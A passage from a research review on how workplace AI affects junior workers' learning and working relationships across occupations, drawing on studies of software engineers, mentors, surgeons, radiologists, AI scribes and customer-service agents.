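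## Whether early-career workers lose more than experienced ones

Early-career workers probably have more to lose than experienced ones when AI displaces colleagues, because they have more to learn and fewer people know them yet. When a junior engineer asks a colleague why her program keeps crashing, she may get better at finding such faults herself, and the colleague gets to know her and might recommend her for a project next year. AI can now give her many of the same answers, often faster, but how much skill she gains depends on how she uses it, and asking AI doesn't introduce her to anyone who could recommend her. The evidence for this difference is indirect, since the studies so far don't compare how much contact junior and senior staff lose when their company adopts AI.

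### What sitting near colleagues is worth

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides the best evidence on what juniors gain from colleagues, though it isn't about AI. It covers software engineers at a large US online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team sat together often depended on whether a nearby desk was free when someone joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so the teams that had sat together lost more contact than the split teams.

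Engineers at this firm must have colleagues review their code before it goes live, and the reviewers' written comments record the help they give. While the offices were open, engineers whose team sat together received 23.9% more comments per program than those on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap was 7.1%. Comparing each engineer's feedback before and after the closure, the researchers estimate that losing nearby teammates reduced it by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, so the teams that sat together are unlikely to have simply had work that needed more feedback.

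The loss was mainly among engineers who were young or new to the firm. Compared with similar engineers on split teams, newer engineers lost about 2.0 comments per program and young engineers about 2.5. Women lost 3.7 and men 1.0, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback once they couldn't do so in person. Engineers who were neither young nor new had no detectable loss.

All these comments were online, so anyone could have written them from home. Talking in person apparently led people to write to each other more, and engineers who sat near their teammates also asked 48% more follow-up questions. If AI replaces the short conversations at a junior's desk, it could also reduce exchanges it wasn't meant to replace. The comparison with remote work is imperfect, though, because AI doesn't stop colleagues from meeting.

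The feedback seems to have built lasting skill. While everyone was at home and getting similar amounts of feedback, engineers whose teams had sat together were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, a large difference given that only about 3.5% of programs had such bugs. However, the firm's data on code quality begin after the offices closed, so the researchers couldn't check whether these engineers had written better code from the start. The return to the office provides stronger evidence. When the firm asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers on local teams introduced fewer bugs than those with distant teammates, and new engineers improved about twice as much as the average.

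This training also helped their careers, though mostly at other companies. During the closure, 1.2% of the engineers from teams that had sat together left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the first group had left for a better job, compared with a sixth of the second. In an earlier version of the study, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) reported that sitting together slowed pay rises at first and increased them later. In the 2026 version, total pay is similar on both kinds of team, so the benefit to people who stayed is less certain.

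Experienced engineers bore much of the burden of this. While the offices were open, senior engineers whose teams sat together wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, at a firm where engineers typically wrote about two. Most of that gap closed when everyone began working from home. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut". She got more done at home, and had feared that she had the extra time because she was helping junior colleagues less.

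These figures make AI look attractive, because if it could give juniors equally good feedback, senior staff would get their time back and nobody would have to move desks. Whether it can depends partly on the quality of its answers and partly on whether juniors build skill by using it.

### Faster answers

AI seems to help beginners most when it supplies what experienced colleagues already know. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents at a large software firm. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, AI assistance raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% but did little for the most experienced. If a novice solved two customers' problems an hour and an expert solved three, a 34% gain would take the novice to about 2.7, closing two thirds of the gap.

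That figure describes work done with the AI's help, so it is weak evidence of how well the same agents would do alone. But some people who work with juniors think the juniors are learning more. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but added that "they definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". Another engineer there thought AI made juniors bolder in choosing projects. These are impressions, and nobody tested the juniors, but a senior engineer who misses their questions has little reason to make up a benefit of AI.

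*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills with it. In *It's just his AI and my AI going back and forth* (Munis, 2026), Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the consulting firm Cognizant, makes a similar claim about recruits, saying that companies can hire more school graduates and "take them to expertise faster".

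Juniors may also ask AI questions they would never have asked a person, and in those cases AI doesn't replace a conversation with a colleague. The fear of looking incompetent is probably strongest in people whose colleagues haven't yet seen them do good work. At the online retailer, women asked fewer people for feedback when they couldn't ask in person, and some of them might have welcomed a chatbot.

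### Whether juniors turn away from colleagues more

If junior workers gain the most from AI's answers, they may also have the most reason to stop asking colleagues. Chow and colleagues conclude from their vignette study that non-managers' working relationships are more vulnerable to AI than managers' are. In the vignettes with AI, junior staff scored 0.50 points lower than managers on wanting a colleague's help, and senior staff scored 0.41 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5.

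But these gaps don't show that AI affected the groups differently. Suppose managers average 4.1 with AI and 4.3 without it, while juniors average 3.6 with AI and 3.8 without it. AI would then have lowered both scores by 0.2, and juniors would have lost no more than managers. The researchers compared the groups only within the AI scenes, so the gap could have existed without AI. Managers may score higher because they like consulting others or because their job requires it.

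Participants also rated scenes without AI, so the researchers could check whether the gap was smaller there. The answer would be very uncertain, because only 21 of the 248 participants were managers and each rated at most two such scenes. These managers were also unusual, since the study excluded anyone who supervised more than one person.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about career stage. The survey's label for the junior group was "skilled office worker", which could describe someone with 20 years' experience. Juniors and seniors differed by less than a tenth of a point, and how long people had worked at their organisation made no difference. Every colleague in the scenes was a peer who had been at the organisation about as long as the participant, so the scenes didn't test whether a new employee who uses AI still wants advice from someone much more experienced.

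### Getting the work done and learning to do it

The worry about skill is that AI lets junior workers skip the struggle with problems that they learn from. One engineer at Anthropic described debugging as reading a lot of code that doesn't solve the problem but shows how the whole system works. Engineers do much less of this reading when Claude goes straight to the fault.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial. According to Anthropic's summary, 52 mostly junior software engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code if asked. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, and they took it without AI.

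Engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on what the engineers asked AI for. Four who let it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as those who worked without it. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more motivated programmers. Still, the result fits the idea that people learn what they have to work out for themselves.

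The trial compared AI with working alone, not with asking a colleague. A colleague who just types the fix may teach as little as an AI that does the same. But a busy colleague has a reason to explain the fix, because otherwise the junior will soon need help again. At the online retailer, outside engineers read a sample of the review comments and judged that about half gave reasons. Participants in the trial also took the quiz straight after the task, so the results can't show whether the gap would last.

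Two other studies suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round, and making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often. But people who were struggling with the puzzles may have asked for help more, which could partly explain why they did worse.

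*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Those whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for people linked to the teams of two elite competitions. Among newcomers who reached one of those competitions, those who shifted further towards this kind of practice tended to do better when AI was not allowed. The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who used it to learn rather than those who used it to avoid practising. Both groups can hand in equally good work, so an employer may struggle to tell them apart.

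*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that companies that run AI systems can see how millions of people use them, but not what those people could do without them. Experiments can test that, but only on small groups over short periods. A firm could therefore measure high output from its junior staff and discover years later that few of them can run a project.

### Becoming known

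*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) examines mentoring when mentors can no longer learn much about newcomers from their work. It studies Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source software with a mentor. The study draws on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviews with 15 mentors and organisers.

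Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and by small tasks they completed in advance, but AI can now do both. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply. As with the thank-you notes, work that anyone can produce is weak evidence about the person who sent it.

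Mentors responded by relying more on people's history. One said that even an AI-generated application did not matter if the applicant had contributed for months, because the mentors already knew that the person was capable. This favors experienced workers, who can start using AI and still rely on a reputation they built without it, while newcomers have to build theirs when good work earns less credit.

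The change sometimes led to more contact. Some organisations began interviewing applicants live or watching them write code, and one organiser said they now had to meet people in person more often. Several mentors asked contributors to explain their code, which tests their understanding and helps them learn. Xing and colleagues favour such rules over bans on AI because mentors found it nearly impossible to prove that AI had written something.

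But much of the extra contact was checking. One mentor estimated that reviewing AI-assisted work took 20 to 30% longer, and another complained of contributors who sent 5,000 lines of code and expected a full review within two days. One organisation left the programme because the work had become too much. Former newcomers often return as mentors, so when a mentor gives up, the programme also loses the people they would have trained.

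The study is limited because Xing and colleagues interviewed no newcomers and because people with complaints are more likely to post on a mailing list. Open-source mentors also deal with strangers who apply from anywhere, while companies interview new employees before hiring them and see them every day. A manager who talks to a recruit about her own reports can usually tell within weeks whether she understands them.

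AI can also weaken a junior employee's relationship with the manager whose support she needs. Leena Rinne of Skillsoft told Munis that if she always asked AI how to reply, "I don't actually learn how to build a relationship with my boss". Rinne's firm sells AI coaching, but her concern is reasonable. Formerly close colleagues can reconnect after years of silence, as the executives who revived old ties did, but someone who spent her first two years asking a chatbot for help may have no close colleagues to reconnect with.

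### Who pays for the training

All of this assumes that companies still hire juniors, and economists who model apprenticeship worry that AI will give them less reason to. Juniors usually do routine work for less than it is worth in exchange for training from experienced colleagues. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes this arrangement in law firms, where an associate's routine work covers her salary and keeps her at the firm long enough to become an expert. If AI does the routine work, she has little to offer in exchange for training.

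In *Training in the Age of AI*, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo find that AI has two opposing effects on this bargain, which Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) calls raising the floor and raising the ceiling. The floor is what AI can do alone, below which a junior adds nothing. The ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. Training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if the ceiling is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the floor.

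A hypothetical law firm shows where the number comes from. A fully trained lawyer produces work worth 100 a year. A trainee works unpaid until she knows everything, but she can leave at any time and earn the full value of the work she can already do. If the firm taught her everything at once, she would leave, so it has to teach her gradually.

How gradually the firm trains her depends on how patient she is. Suppose that she and the firm both value money a year from now about 10% less than money today. Earning 100 a year starting in ten years is then worth as much to her as earning 37 a year starting now. The firm can therefore keep her for ten years if she can produce 37 a year at the start and it raises that by about 10% a year. Her output grows as fast as the delay reduces its value, so each year is worth about 37 to the firm in today's money, and all ten are worth 368. With five years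 of training, she would have to start at 61, and the total would be only 303 because she would finish sooner. With fifteen years, she would have to start at 22, and the total would be 335. Ten years is the best length for the firm, and the starting level of 37 is 100 divided by *e*.

Now clients stop paying for anyone who can't do better than AI.

| What AI can do alone | What a trained lawyer can do | Best length of training | Value of the trainee's work to the firm |
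|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 50 | 200 | 10 years | 736 |

If AI can do work worth 20, nothing changes, because the trainee starts at 37 anyway. If AI can do work worth 50, the firm must teach her that much at the outset, so it has less left to teach and she leaves sooner. If AI can do work worth 80, her work is worth only 179, and the firm won't hire her if hiring and teaching her costs 200. But if AI also doubles what a trained lawyer can produce, training becomes worth more than before.

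Working relationships depend on how long training lasts as well as whether it happens. A trainee who stays for two years instead of ten has far less time to learn who knows what, or to find someone who will speak up for her. But she would start with more advanced work, which might bring her closer to senior colleagues than years of checking documents would.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models the effects of automation across generations. Everyone in the model starts as a novice and later becomes an expert. Experts need routine tasks done, which either novices or machines can do. Novices who do these tasks meet experts and learn the skill of the best one they meet, unless they have a better idea of their own. Cheaper machines benefit current experts immediately but leave novices with fewer experts to learn from. Because novices have no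 savings to pay for training and nobody takes later generations into account, the economy in the model automates too much.

Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by 0.35. At 30%, slower growth would erase a one-off productivity gain of 7% within 20 years, and output would end the century 14% lower than without AI. Ide presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. They exclude any new ideas that AI might contribute, and they depend on the assumption that every entry-level task teaches something, which may not be true.

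AI that gives people access to expert knowledge could make up for part of the loss in Ide's model. But it could also make novices less eager to learn, since they could rely on the AI later. AI that helps novices avoid mistakes without replacing them doesn't have this drawback, because it makes them more useful and keeps them working with experts.

Hiring data give these models some support. Ide cites a 2025 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13%. Their August 2026 update puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in such jobs 19% below that of their peers. But Emanuel and colleagues attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024 to remote work, and that rise began before generative AI spread. At the online retailer, over half of newly hired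 engineers were under 29 while the offices were open, compared with less than a third while they were closed. The firm seems to have hired more experienced engineers when it could no longer easily teach junior ones. If AI makes teaching harder or less profitable, other firms may do the same.

### What experienced workers lose

Senior staff gain time when juniors ask AI instead, and the retailer's figures suggest the gain is large. But they could also lose a part of the job many of them like. The Anthropic engineer who thought juniors now learned faster was still sad about the change. At the retailer, engineers over 40 were 5.7 percentage points more likely to come into the office if their teammates were based there. Emanuel and colleagues note that these engineers probably do the most mentoring, though they may just enjoy the company.

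Mentors also learn from mentoring. One told Xing and colleagues that debugging with a contributor took serious mental effort and "helped me grow along with my contributor". Juniors may also bring in new methods, and one engineer at Anthropic thought juniors were perhaps the most eager to try new technology. A senior who no longer hears juniors' questions may be late to learn that a tool has changed, or that everyone new misunderstands the same part of the system. How often this happens is unknown, because studies of mentoring mostly measure how the junior benefits.

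Experienced workers are less likely to lose their own skills, but it can still happen. One senior engineer at Anthropic said he mainly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he had developed the hard way. He said he would worry more if he were earlier in his career. Others feared that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, and some sometimes did a task by hand to stay sharp. Seniors get similar practice from explaining faults to juniors, so they could slowly lose some of their expertise if juniors ask fewer questions.

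Some of what juniors learn from senior colleagues may move into written documents. Choudhuri found that developers at Microsoft were writing down what they had learned from experience as instructions and standards for AI to follow. A junior could read these documents too, and might learn things that no senior had found time to tell her. But her senior colleagues would not get to know her this way.

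## Whether the effects are larger in occupations built on working together

Occupations that depend on working together don't consistently lose more or less contact than others when a new tool arrives. Surgeons in training lost most of their hands-on practice when robots let senior surgeons operate alone, and doctors at one hospital made far fewer visits to radiologists once they could see X-rays on their own screens. But AI that writes doctors' notes seems to make doctors more attentive to patients. The reason people need each other seems to matter more than how much time they spend together. But each of these studies covers a single occupation, and the two clearest losses came from older technology, so any comparison between occupations is rough.

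### Why people need each other

Some tasks can't be split into parts that people do separately. Two paramedics, for example, have to lift a stretcher at the same moment. Some errors are hard to catch alone. A doctor who writes down ten times the right dose may well misread it again when she checks, but a pharmacist will probably notice. People also learn some skills from each other while they work. And some clients need to trust a person, as when a patient deciding whether to have an operation wants to talk to the surgeon.

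AI can meet some of these needs better than others. It can check a dose and explain a procedure, but a chatbot can't lift a stretcher, and a patient may not accept its reassurance. How exposed an occupation is to AI may therefore depend heavily on why it requires joint work.

Researchers who compare occupations often use O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Workers surveyed for it report how often they have face-to-face discussions, from never to every day, and how important working with a group or team is to their job. The answers show how much contact a job involves but not its purpose. A surgeon and a receptionist may both report face-to-face discussions every day, and their answers don't distinguish discussions with colleagues from those with clients.

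Occupations built on working together could lose the most contact to AI because they have the most to lose, or the least because people in them can't skip that contact. Suppose nurses on a ward have 200 exchanges with colleagues a week, of which AI can replace 5%, while analysts have 40, of which it can replace half. The nurses lose 10 exchanges and the analysts lose 20. If AI could replace 15% of the nurses' exchanges, they would lose 30, but they would still keep 85% of their exchanges while the analysts kept only half. A teamwork score measures only how many exchanges people have, not what share AI can replace. It also doesn't measure how much each lost exchange matters, and on a ward, a colleague might have caught a wrong dose during one of them.

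### The second pair of hands

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, and used interviews to study how surgeons learn at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs help from residents, the doctors training to be surgeons. A surgical robot holds the instruments, and the surgeon controls it from a console several feet from the patient. In robotic surgery, residents could do little more than clear smoke and fluid from the patient's body, or watch from a second console. Beane says in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that they got "ten to twenty times less practice".

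The practice residents did get was also worse, because senior surgeons constantly corrected them in front of everyone and kept taking back control. Only a minority became competent, largely by bending the rules and doing much of their learning away from the people who were supposed to teach them. These residents specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They also rehearsed on simulators, watched operations on YouTube, and operated with little supervision when hospital policy required more.

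Residents may underrate how much they do. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, surveyed residents at one US training programme and compared their estimates of their part in operations with their actual time at the console. But Beane also watched hundreds of operations, so his conclusion doesn't rest only on what residents told him.

A surgical robot could exclude residents even though nobody designed it to. Suppose an operation takes a senior surgeon three hours alone and four with a resident at the controls. In open surgery she can't operate alone, so she never has to weigh up the extra hour. Teaching is a by-product of needing help, like the ties that Coleman described. With the robot she can operate alone, so each lesson happens only if she decides it is worth an extra hour in the operating theatre.

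The robot's maker introduced a second console, which lets a senior surgeon hand control to a trainee. This makes it easier to share an operation, but the senior surgeon still has to choose to do so. Beane writes on Robohub that the second console made no notable difference to residents' time at the controls at his sites. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* includes a more encouraging study, in which 15 trainees learned on two consoles over four years. They were more satisfied with their training, and the team interacted more than in the usual robotic teaching, but the study had no single-console group for comparison.

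The same robot also made surgeons depend more on other people in the room. For most of the operation, the surgeon can't see the patient's body or the robot. The American Association for Physician Leadership points out that if one of the robot's arms hits the patient's head, she won't know unless someone tells her. Because she relies more on colleagues to tell her what they see, even as she needs less physical help from the resident, a measure of teamwork for the whole operating theatre might miss the resident's loss.

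Like these robots, generative AI can make a trainee optional, though the robots are not generative AI and the surgeon controls their movements. The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018) argues that letting trainees work with experts often takes time and money and leads to errors, so organisations seeking productivity adopt many technologies that let experts work without trainees. A law firm partner who uses AI to find relevant cases no longer needs a junior lawyer for that, and the junior no longer sees how the partner turns those cases into an argument.

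The loss may be smaller or larger with AI than with surgical robots. A junior lawyer can ask AI to explain a case, whereas a surgical robot couldn't answer a resident's questions. Beane thinks AI could help by teaching trainees when they struggle and telling mentors when to step in. But surgical residents could at least watch from inside the room, and a junior lawyer may not see the work if the supervising partner does it with AI at home.

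### When doctors stopped visiting radiologists

When hospitals kept X-rays on film, doctors often had to walk to the radiology department to see a patient's images, and while there they could ask a radiologist about them. Digital archives then made the images available on screens throughout the hospital. *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1999) measured the effect of this change at the Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center. In-person consultation rates fell by 82% for ordinary X-rays and by 44% for cross-sectional images, such as CT scans, even though the department was doing more examinations. The main reason was that doctors could easily see the images elsewhere.

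Of every 100 visits about X-rays, 18 would remain, compared with 56 of every 100 about cross-sectional images. Many doctors can recognise a broken wrist on an X-ray, but a CT scan shows the body in a long series of slices and is harder to interpret. Doctors probably gave up most of the visits they had made only to get the picture, and kept more of those where they wanted an expert's judgement. Anthropic's staff similarly described taking routine questions to Claude and saving the harder ones for colleagues.

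Visits may have turned into phone calls, but the evidence is mixed. At University Hospital Ghent, calls to radiologists also fell, by 40%, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Calls to the department's administrative staff fell by nearly 80%, so contact that needed an expert again fell less. Another study, reported by Health Imaging, found that radiologists got more questions from other doctors after the change, because those doctors had become more interested in the images and better able to view them. *The Radiology Virtual Reading Room* cites a study in which radiologists still got a phone call as often as every four minutes.

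In *Clinicians’ perspective of picture archiving and communication systems*, a survey at a Johannesburg hospital, 98% of doctors agreed that digital images had made consultation easier. But the question combined conversations with radiologists and those among other doctors, so doctors could have been talking more to each other and less to radiologists.

All the radiologists interviewed for a study described in AuntMinnie's *Fostering radiologist-clinician relationships in the age of PACS* believed that they interacted much less with other doctors than before. They also thought they were less likely to know relevant facts about the patients, and found it harder to suggest other possible diagnoses. Doctors who came for an image would often have mentioned why they were worried, which a count of their questions would miss. A tool that gives people everything they used to ask a colleague for can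 therefore leave that colleague knowing less.

Digital archives delivered images but didn't interpret them. AI that can also interpret CT scans could make many of the remaining visits unnecessary, so the fall in visits for ordinary X-rays may be the better guide to what happens next. That depends on whether doctors trust the AI's reading of a difficult scan enough not to ask a person.

### AI that writes the doctor's notes

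An ambient AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. Doctors mostly used to write these notes themselves, so the scribe takes over work that involved few colleagues. The patient still has to see the doctor, which makes scribes a good test of whether AI leaves unavoidable contact between people intact.

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed 263 clinicians, mostly doctors, in six US health systems before and after they used an AI scribe for 30 days. The clinicians' rating of how well they could give patients undivided attention rose from 6.51 to 8.56 on a 10-point scale. The share with symptoms of burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

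The study had no comparison group, and 40% of the 451 people who began it didn't complete both surveys. Those who disliked the scribe may have been more likely to drop out. The answers weren't anonymous, the scribe's vendor sent the surveys in five of the six systems, and the second survey introduced its questions with the words "With Abridge", the product's name. Some of the large rise in attention may reflect what clinicians thought they were supposed to say.

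The benefit appears smaller in patients' own ratings. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that, in a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening after visits with AI notes, compared with 76.6% after other visits. Patients were not significantly more likely to recommend the department after visits with AI notes. A study by Owens and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, suggests that expectations affect such ratings. In its open phase, 288 patients reported that doctors were more focused on them. In a masked phase with 304 patients, meant to rule out the effect of knowing about the tool, ratings of the relationship did not differ.

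Doctors interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* said they could look at their patients more and nod while listening. One doctor thought that patients with mental health problems felt "more heard" when the doctor wasn't typing. A general score for the doctor-patient relationship might not show a benefit that matters mainly to these patients.

Randomised evidence on patients is still scarce. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% relative to having no scribe, and the other made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more time. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) is a planned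 analysis of patients' ratings from the same trial, including ratings of whether the doctor listened carefully and spent enough time with them. Its registry entry, last edited in January 2026, gives no results.

These studies show less about contact among staff, because neither Olson and colleagues nor Lukac and colleagues counted how often doctors talked to nurses or to each other. The time saved is probably too small to affect those conversations much. Olson and colleagues put it at about 11 minutes per working day, all outside clinic hours, when colleagues may have gone home.

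For some doctors, though, an AI scribe replaces a colleague. Before the study, 16% of the clinicians in Olson and colleagues' sample had used human scribes, who write notes for them. Emergency departments have also hired human scribes, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which these scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36%. An AI scribe is cheaper to put in every room, but it won't become a colleague who remembers how the doctor works.

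A medical note is also a message to the next person who treats the patient, so AI-drafted notes are AI-mediated communication between colleagues. Doctors in the randomised trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". A nurse who spots one has to call the doctor, which increases contact between them but may reduce trust. A nurse who doesn't know the doctor well enough to guess the intended meaning may miss the error. It is unknown whether either happens often enough to matter for working relationships.

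### Developers who work more on their own

Software developers can divide much of their work, but they still have to agree on what to build and combine what they write. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied how the coding tool GitHub Copilot changed the balance between working alone and working together among open-source developers. From June 2022, GitHub gave it free to maintainers of projects above a cut-off in a secret ranking. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so the researchers compared their maintainers. From a panel of 187,489 developers, they kept the 50,032 who maintained ranked projects and hadn't used Copilot during its earlier trial period.

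Developers who qualified for free access spent a larger share of their recorded activity on coding, up 5.4 percentage points from about 44%. The share spent on project management fell 10 points from about 40%. Much of project management is contact with others, since it includes discussing and assigning problems and reviewing other people's code. Developers assigned fewer problems to other people and asked for fewer reviews. They also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers than developers who didn't qualify, who had 22.

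These large falls are hard to reconcile with how few people used the tool. Near the cut-off, about 16% of the developers who qualified ever used Copilot, compared with about 10% of those who didn't qualify. The falls are averages across everyone who qualified. If those 16% had been typical developers who spent 40% of their activity on project management, and Copilot had led them all to stop doing it, the average would have fallen by about 6 points, less than the 10 reported. If they had also stopped working with all 22 of their peers, the average number of peers would have fallen by between three and four, compared with the 17 reported.

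The Copilot users may already have done far more project management and had far more peers than other developers. Their use of Copilot may also have changed how others in their projects worked. Otherwise, some of the gap must come from something besides Copilot, such as a difference between projects on the two sides of the cut-off. The researchers tested for signs that developers or GitHub had manipulated the ranking and found none. Other statistical methods also showed a shift towards coding, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

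Developers who qualified engaged with about 15 more new projects than the others and moved from large projects to smaller ones, so having fewer peers doesn't necessarily mean they lost touch with people they used to work with. Most employees are less free to make such a move because they can't leave their department for a quieter one. The shift was similar among developers who used a company email address, but the data cover only public work on GitHub. A developer who stopped discussing a fault there might have discussed it in a private chat instead.

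If the shift is real, maintainers may welcome it more than the people who used to get their reviews. Many maintainers are overburdened with requests, like the experts in the research on collaborative overload, and would rather write code. However, at the consulting firm that Tomaz and colleagues studied, developers with AI said they spent more time reviewing each other's work. Both results could be right, because colleagues on a shared project eventually have to combine their code, while an open-source developer can start a new project alone.

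### Customers who write less

Customer service agents depend much more on their customers' trust than on each other. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,940 recently hired agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and customers couldn't see that a suggestion came from AI.

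With the assistant, agents identified problems 7.9% faster and customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. These averages include many chats without AI, because agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Customers were still just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't give agents any new powers, such as approving a refund that the rules didn't allow.

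The conversation also became less equal. When agents used the AI, they replied faster and sent more messages for each one they received. Customers sent shorter and simpler messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes". This continued in the later part of the chat, after the AI had stopped making suggestions. Customers may have needed to explain less because the agent had already understood them, which would fit the higher ratings. But agents who hear less from customers may also learn less from them, for example about a product that keeps arriving broken, and the trial didn't measure whether this happened.

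The averages seem to hide large differences between agents. According to Ni and colleagues, access to AI raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest prior ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Agents handle several chats at once, and the highest-rated ones spent more time away from each customer when they used the AI, apparently because they were starting other chats. Customers left waiting may feel neglected even if each reply is good.

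However, these two figures may be exaggerated, because agents with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to do better in the next even if nothing changes, since some of them were just unlucky. Among the lowest-rated agents with AI, average ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98, an increase almost exactly as large as the estimated effect. That implies that equally low-rated agents without AI barely improved, which would be surprising.

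The trial can't show whether AI displaced contact between colleagues, because the agents worked independently and 84% of the company's official agents were fully remote. It does show that AI can contribute more to a conversation with a client without lowering the client's opinion of the agent, at least when the client doesn't know about the AI's part and is asking to exchange a parcel. The result might not hold for more distressing conversations, such as one with a patient about a frightening diagnosis.

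### Most to lose, or least

Surgery and radiology fit the prediction that occupations built on joint work have the most to lose. Whether two surgeons need to work together on a patient turned out to depend on the technology, though before surgical robots that contact might have seemed impossible to skip. The Copilot study fits the prediction more weakly, because its figures are doubtful and open-source developers can easily choose to work alone.

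The doctors with AI scribes and the agents at Alibaba fit the opposite prediction, but only for contact with clients, where the conversation was the service. Residents, by contrast, were in the operating theatre partly because the surgeon needed help, and doctors visited radiologists partly because they needed to see images. When a tool provided the help or the images, much of this contact ended, and with it the teaching and the exchange of news about patients. An occupation could therefore keep all its contact with clients while losing much of the contact between colleagues.

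A fairer test would give the same tool to several occupations in one organisation and count the exchanges among colleagues in each. The trial at the European technology services firm came closest. It gave sales and technical support staff the same assistant, and the two groups gained different kinds of contact from it. But both are office jobs, and neither depends on physical help from colleagues.

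None of these studies followed ward nurses, teachers or ambulance crews using AI at work, but the reasons these workers need each other suggest what to look for. Two paramedics will still have to lift the stretcher together and will probably keep talking on the way to the hospital. Nurses also share a ward, but they pass on much of what they know at shift handover. If AI writes the handover and the outgoing nurse leaves early, the incoming nurse can't ask her whether a patient is usually this confused.

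Teachers would score high on measures of face-to-face contact, but most of that contact is with pupils. Much of their contact with other teachers may come from sharing lesson plans or asking how to deal with a difficult class, and a chatbot can help with both. A school could therefore look like one of the workplaces best protected from AI even as its teachers gradually talked to each other less.

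## Whether the way AI is set up changes the effect

The way AI is set up seems to change its effect on working relationships. In experiments, the effect depended on whether colleagues could see a person's use of AI, and on whether AI that suggested messages took account of their readers. How much of a task AI did made no clear difference to whether people wanted a colleague's help. But the participants judged imaginary scenes or met strangers for a single session, so the results are useful for choosing which features to test in a company but less reliable for predicting what would happen there.

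### What colleagues can see

In half of the AI scenes that Chow and colleagues wrote, people used AI privately, and in the other half they used it in a shared workspace where colleagues could read the exchange, as some products now allow. Help-seeking was 0.31 points lower on the five-point scale with private use than with shared use, and felt connection was 0.34 points lower. Both gaps are larger than the average differences between scenes with and without AI, which were 0.24 for help-seeking and 0.25 for felt connection.

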